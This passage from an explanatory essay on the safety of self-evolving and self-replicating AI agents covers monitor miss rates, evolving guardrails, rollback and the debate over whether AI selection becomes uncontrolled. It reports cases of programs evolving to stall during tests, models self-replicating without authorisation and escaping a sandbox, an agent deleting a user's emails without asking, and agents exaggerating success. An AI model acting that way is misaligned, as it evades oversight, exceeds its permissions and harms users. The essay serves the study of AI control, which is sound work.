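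Suppose an evolving system proposes 2,000 candidates a week, 40 of them are harmful, and the monitor performs as it did in that test. It would flag about 28 harmful candidates and 191 safe ones, which together make up 11% of the total. If a person takes 15 minutes to review each candidate, the flagged ones would take about 55 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 2,000. The other 12 or so harmful candidates would get through without review.

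The reviewers' work would double to 110 hours if either the search ran twice as fast or the candidates were unfamiliar enough to take half an hour each. A team with 70 hours could then check only 64% of what the monitor flagged. It would have to slow the search, restrict how much candidates change, hire help, or accept more risk.

The monitor has two problems besides the hours of review it requires. Seven out of eight flagged candidates would be harmless, which could cause the same fatigue that makes human selection hard. The monitor is also weakest on tool changes, where Das and colleagues found the most failures. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 54.8% when it had changed its tools, because an agent's reasoning can be harmless even when the tool it then runs is faulty. At that rate, the monitor would miss 18 of the 40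 harmful candidates. Reviewers could use their time better by inspecting each new tool once, before the agent starts to reuse it.

### Safeguards that evolve too

A monitor trained on early versions may miss the failures of later ones. Sheth and colleagues therefore propose overseers and benchmarks that evolve alongside the system.

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, an evolving overseer that uses language models to write small programs that check an agent's planned actions. It stores these programs and combines them with new ones when similar risks come up. EVOLVE outperformed four other safeguards on three benchmarks, but the agents it guarded weren't evolving, so its ability to keep up with an evolving agent is untested.

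One of their experiments suggests that it would lag behind. Accuracy was nearly perfect while the cases were easy, dropped as hard ones arrived, and recovered only after the system had built enough new checks. If an agent kept finding new ways to fail, the system might spend much of its time without enough checks to catch them.

A language model flagged security weaknesses in more than 20% of the newly written checking programs. In the worst-affected area for one model, a separate auditing step reduced the share with weaknesses from 44.78% to 8.20%.

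Results from evolving tests are also hard to compare over time. If an agent fails 10% of this month's tests and 5% of next month's, it may have become safer or the tests may have become easier. A developer could keep a fixed set of tests to measure trends and use the evolving ones to look for new failures.

### Limiting how much changes at once

Sheth and colleagues also propose limiting how far each product may differ from the last. Lehman similarly suggests that small changes to a safe controller are more likely than large ones to leave it safe.

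Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, tested a related way to preserve skills. They let a language model rewrite an agent's workflow to handle complex customer-service tasks. In one version, they also gave the model reminders of the original workflow's objectives and output rules. With the reminders, the final agent scored 52.8% on simple tasks and 33.4% on complex ones, compared with 41.8% and 23.9% without them. Without the reminders, the workflow had accumulated extra checks, some of which rejected good actions. Limiting change didn't slow learning here, which is further evidence against a strict trade-off between the two, but the study measured skills, not safety.

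Yu and colleagues also show mathematically why the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. If a system already does its old tasks as well as it can, a small step of length *r* raises its loss on them by about ½kr², where *k* is how sharply that loss curves in that direction. A step of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.5 where the curvature is 100, but by only about 0.005 where it is 1. Similarly, deleting the one line that asks a user for confirmation could matter more than rewriting a hundred others. Small steps also add up, so a budget should limit both the size of each step and the total distance from the last tested version.

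### Lineage records and rollback

If a harmful change gets through, the developer needs to find it and undo it. Shao and colleagues recommend recording every self-modification in a log the agent can't alter, saving versions of the agent and marking those known to be safe, and having a tested way to restore the safe ones. They didn't test these measures. DoppelVet keeps a similar log and can restore an earlier state, but Duan and colleagues turned off monitoring and rollback for their ten-generation comparison, so DoppelVet's good results there don't show whether rollback works.

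A complete record lets developers trace faults quickly. If a fault persists once it has appeared, a developer with 1,000 saved versions can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the start of the fault, and repeat, finding the version where it began in about ten tests. The record has to include the versions themselves, because rerunning the search may not reproduce them. Sheth and colleagues note that small differences can make an open-ended system develop completely differently, and an agent that deals with real users can't have the same conversations again.

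Removing a fault takes more work in a branching population. In an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, a faulty agent may have had descendants before anyone noticed the fault, and the developer has to find and retest them all. If the system also combines parts of different parents, the fault may have spread to lineages that look unrelated.

Rolling back a system doesn't undo the actions it has already taken. Another OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after its memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Restoring the agent's earlier memory would bring back the instruction but wouldn't recover the deleted emails. Actions that rollback can't undo need a confirmation step enforced by separate software, so that the agent can't forget or edit it.

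## Selection that no developer controls

A developer can roll back a faulty agent only if they still have its earlier versions and control the computers that run the later ones. When agents run outside the developer's control, other people and programs decide which versions survive. Users copy a prompt they like and edit it, companies drop agents that lose money, and an agent with access to a server might start a copy of itself. This selection happens without anyone writing a fitness function, because the fittest versions are the ones that keep getting copied.

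### Three conditions for natural selection

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin published in 1970: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants survive and reproduce more than others. None of these conditions requires DNA, and AI systems already meet all three to some degree.

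Variation comes mostly from deliberate changes. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so copies of a model don't become different by accident. Most computer viruses don't evolve because they spread without varying. But people retrain published models, merge them and write new prompts for them, and some agents rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools.

An agent can inherit more than an animal can, because a copy keeps everything in its parent's files, including what the parent learned while working. The customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds in return for high ratings could pass that habit on to every copy. Agents could also take parts from unrelated systems. An article in Stuff compares this to horizontal gene transfer, in which organisms acquire genes from organisms other than their parents. A language model might identify which functions it needs to survive, then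 find code that supplies them. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection becomes less effective when lineages keep borrowing from one another. A single lineage is then less likely to win, but a harmful trait could still spread by borrowing.

People copy some AI agents far more than others, but reproduction without people is much rarer. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite one experiment in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt to do so, and another in which language models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that neither ability came from evolution. A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* adds that OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. To form an independent population, AI systems must escape and copy themselves, and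 the copies must last long enough to vary and compete.

### Whether selection favours selfish AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would make AI dangerous. As Boudry and Friederich summarise it, competing companies will build many different AI systems and copy the successful ones, which satisfies Lewontin's conditions. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, because those that protect themselves and gather resources usually leave more descendants. Altruism evolves mainly towards relatives, or where a favour is likely to be returned. Hendrycks expects neither reason for altruism to apply between people and AI systems that surpass them in every way.

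Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so dog breeding satisfies them too. Yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or refusing to breed from them. Selfishness is the usual result of *blind* selection, so Hendrycks needs to show that selection among AI systems will be blind.

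Boudry and Friederich think the evolution of AI mostly isn't Darwinian. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat being Darwinian as a matter of degree on several dimensions. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, small undirected changes accumulate in separate lineages. AI engineers instead make large changes on purpose, borrow from competitors and decide which systems to release. Boudry and Friederich call such AI domesticated, meaning only that people control its reproduction. Domesticated AI needn't be safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible.

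An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would need to be selfish already, so its pretence can't explain how selfishness evolved. Their reply addresses deliberate pretence, but evasion can also evolve in organisms with no goals. Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to stall during tests because his filter deleted the ones that didn't. The programs reproduced on their own while he removed some of them, so they are a good model for a population that people only partly control.

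Guided evolution is also less reassuring if the AI guides it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this as movement along an infinite tree, in which each program designs its possible successors. Biological mutations are small and reversible, so a population can settle into a stable distribution, but there is no reason to expect programs moving along the tree to do the same. People can decide which successors run as long as they control the computers, but they can't control which ones a program proposes.

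### Whether breeding can turn into an ecosystem

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry introduced the "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios in the journal PNAS in April 2026. They agree that breeding differs from blind selection, but they worry that breeding could lead to it. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, describes one of their examples of an ecosystem, a simulation called Tierra. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and survival didn't depend on any human-written goal. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites that exploited other parasites. This kind of harm doesn't require intelligence. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

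Their main objection to the comparison with domestic animals is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent acts on computers. The skills that make the agent good at finding security flaws would also help it copy itself.

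Boudry's argument is stronger for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues present as a step towards an ecosystem. People chose the coding tests that largely determine which of its agents have offspring, so it is still a breeder system when judged by who controls reproduction.

The two sides also disagree about whether many independent selectors amount to a breeder. Müller and colleagues point out that anyone can copy and modify a model with published weights. A company might select for docility, while a social media platform selects for engagement and a criminal for skill at hacking. Boudry compares these selectors to the thousands of farmers who shaped medieval crops without a central plan. He thinks they are less likely to produce a single dangerous type because the selectors' aims differ. Differing aims are a reason to expect variety, but one dangerous type could be enough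 to cause harm.

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter that PNAS published in July 2026. In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeding could fail, because people can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour and might miss rare catastrophic faults. Boudry accepts that this is a risk, but notes that breeders worked the same way for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The comparison works best for faults that breeders can notice and correct in time. A breeder who misses a rare fault in one dog can breed more carefully next time, but a single AI escape might be hard to reverse.

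Müller and colleagues expect deception to give AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to replicate. Boudry argues that current language models only appear deceptive. A moth's misleading wing pattern spreads because it helps the moth's genes survive, while a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whom it deceives. But if customers kept agents that exaggerated their success and replaced honest ones, deception would increase the number of copies of the deceptive agents, whether or not any agent wanted it to.

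Müller and colleagues want regulation to address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that excessive caution also has downsides, such as losing the benefits of a technology, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree mainly about how close such agents are and how much damage they could do.

### A market that selected for wrong answers

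*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent's survival depends on money. Each run began with 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with slightly different system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, which involved multiplying pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting the results.

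Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market they paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other they paid 1 unit for every token they wrote, but nothing for mistakes. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one. The language model wrote the new agent's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model that wrote the variations had access to the payment rules, and the agents received no feedback.

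A third condition had no money. The program removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents of their replacements at random. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
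| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

In the second market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote fewer than 100 would profit even if it was always wrong. The surviving prompts contained instructions to skip written working, and one began "You are a silent calculator". Because the model needs written working to do this arithmetic well, selection for short answers also favoured wrong ones.

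The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, separates this effect from changes that arise in copying:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · δ)/w̄

Here z is a trait such as accuracy, w is the number of places an agent and its copies fill in the next round, and δ is the average change in the trait between an agent and those successors. Bars mark population averages. Suppose one agent is 10% accurate and another is 90% accurate, and the first fills both places in the next round because it uses fewer tokens. Average accuracy falls from 50% to 10%. The first term equals this change of −40 points, even though the market does not measure accuracy.

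The second term covers bias in the mutations. Under random removal, w isn't systematically related to accuracy, so the first term averages zero. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. This rise wasn't statistically significant with only ten runs, but it suggests that the model tended to write prompts that improved accuracy. If so, the charge on tokens was strong enough to overcome a bias toward higher accuracy.

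Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of task, and adjusted some settings in a pilot. Their program also did all the copying, so the experiment wasn't an ecosystem. Even so, it makes Boudry's comparison with farmers less reassuring. People can control reproduction and still produce a trait that nobody wanted, if that trait is linked to one they pay for. The danger is greater for work that customers can't easily check, since they would soon notice a calculator that gets 90% of its sums wrong.

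### Containing agents that copy themselves

If agents began to reproduce on their own, attempts to delete them would favour those hardest to delete. Müller and colleagues compare this to the way antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, and conclude that human control over AI reproduction has to be complete.

Imperfect containment might still work if defenders delete escaped agents fast enough. Suppose each escaped agent starts 0.5 further copies on average before defenders delete it. One escape then leads to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1 further copy on average, and the lineage dies out. With an average of 0.99, one escape leads to 99 further copies. If one new copy in 1,000 can spread faster than defenders delete it, the expected number of such copies is 0.001 in the first case and about 0.1 in the second. Defenders need to keep the average well below one because each extra copy is another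 chance for resistance to appear. An agent that can redesign itself after a failed attempt would have better odds than this calculation assumes.

Boudry expects an arms race rather than a disaster. Computer viruses and security software have competed for decades without a catastrophic outcome, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a species can survive an epidemic that kills most of its members, so the parasite comparison is weak evidence against harm short of extinction. Boudry acknowledges a worrying exception, that humans wiped out several species of large animals. He thinks feral AI would face stronger opposition, because people would have well-behaved AI systems on their side.

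A reader of his essay points out that feral dogs keep many traits that people bred into them, such as wagging their tails, so escaped AI might stay fairly docile. But in the experiments on self-evolving agents, some agents became much less likely to refuse harmful requests after ordinary coding work, which is a reason to doubt that the docility would last.

### What safety methods can act on

Most safety methods act on one system at a time, while the danger here also depends on which systems become common:

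| Method | What it can act on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The released model and its exact copies | What other people's versions do |
| Interpretability | Any variant a researcher can obtain | How fast that variant is spreading |
| Testing before release | The version under test | Later changes |
| Monitoring | Systems on computers whose owners run the monitor | Copies elsewhere |
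| Control over copying | Access to weights, accounts and computing power | Copies that are already public |

Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment illustrates the limit of alignment training. Every agent had the same weights and safety training, yet average accuracy ended at 94% in one market and 10% in the other. Better training could still help a great deal, for example by producing a model that refuses to guess, no matter what its prompt says. But it wouldn't stop people from choosing a different model that guesses cheaply.

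Changing the payment rule might also help, but the fine has to be larger when customers check less often. If the customers in the second market checked one answer in ten, a fine of 500 would cost an agent that was always wrong an average of only 50 units per answer. The agent would still earn 100 per answer, so it could survive if its token costs were low enough. Only a fine above 1,000 would guarantee it a loss.

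Müller and colleagues' proposal for central control would act directly on reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how regulators could apply it. Developers of high-impact agents would record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and model versions. Agents couldn't obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Such signatures work only on computers set to block unsigned agents. Someone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware could run agents without them, so the decision to publish weights matters more than any later check.

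### Evidence of a change from breeding to an ecosystem

Rana and Singh would assess five properties of a system: whether it can start copies of itself, whether its changes persist in those copies, how it varies, what selects among the variants, and what it can reach, such as browsers, cloud services or robots. A system with all five could support an ecosystem, but investigators would have to observe the population to show that one had formed.

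The most direct evidence would be agents that no person had started, running on computing power they had obtained themselves and leaving an average of more than one surviving successor each. Rapid growth alone wouldn't be enough, because an assistant also spreads quickly when people keep choosing to copy it. If it kept spreading after its users lost interest, people would no longer control its reproduction.

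Investigators would also need to show that inherited traits explained which agents spread, because one lineage can take over by luck. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, about two-thirds of the founding lineages had disappeared after 25 rounds of random removal. The evidence would be more convincing if the same trait became common in several unrelated lineages, especially a trait that helped agents avoid deletion.

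The change might be gradual. Boudry and Friederich note that house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Cloud companies could look for a similar halfway state by tracking what share of new agents they can trace to a person's request. A falling share would be an early warning, though the tracking wouldn't cover agents running on private computers.
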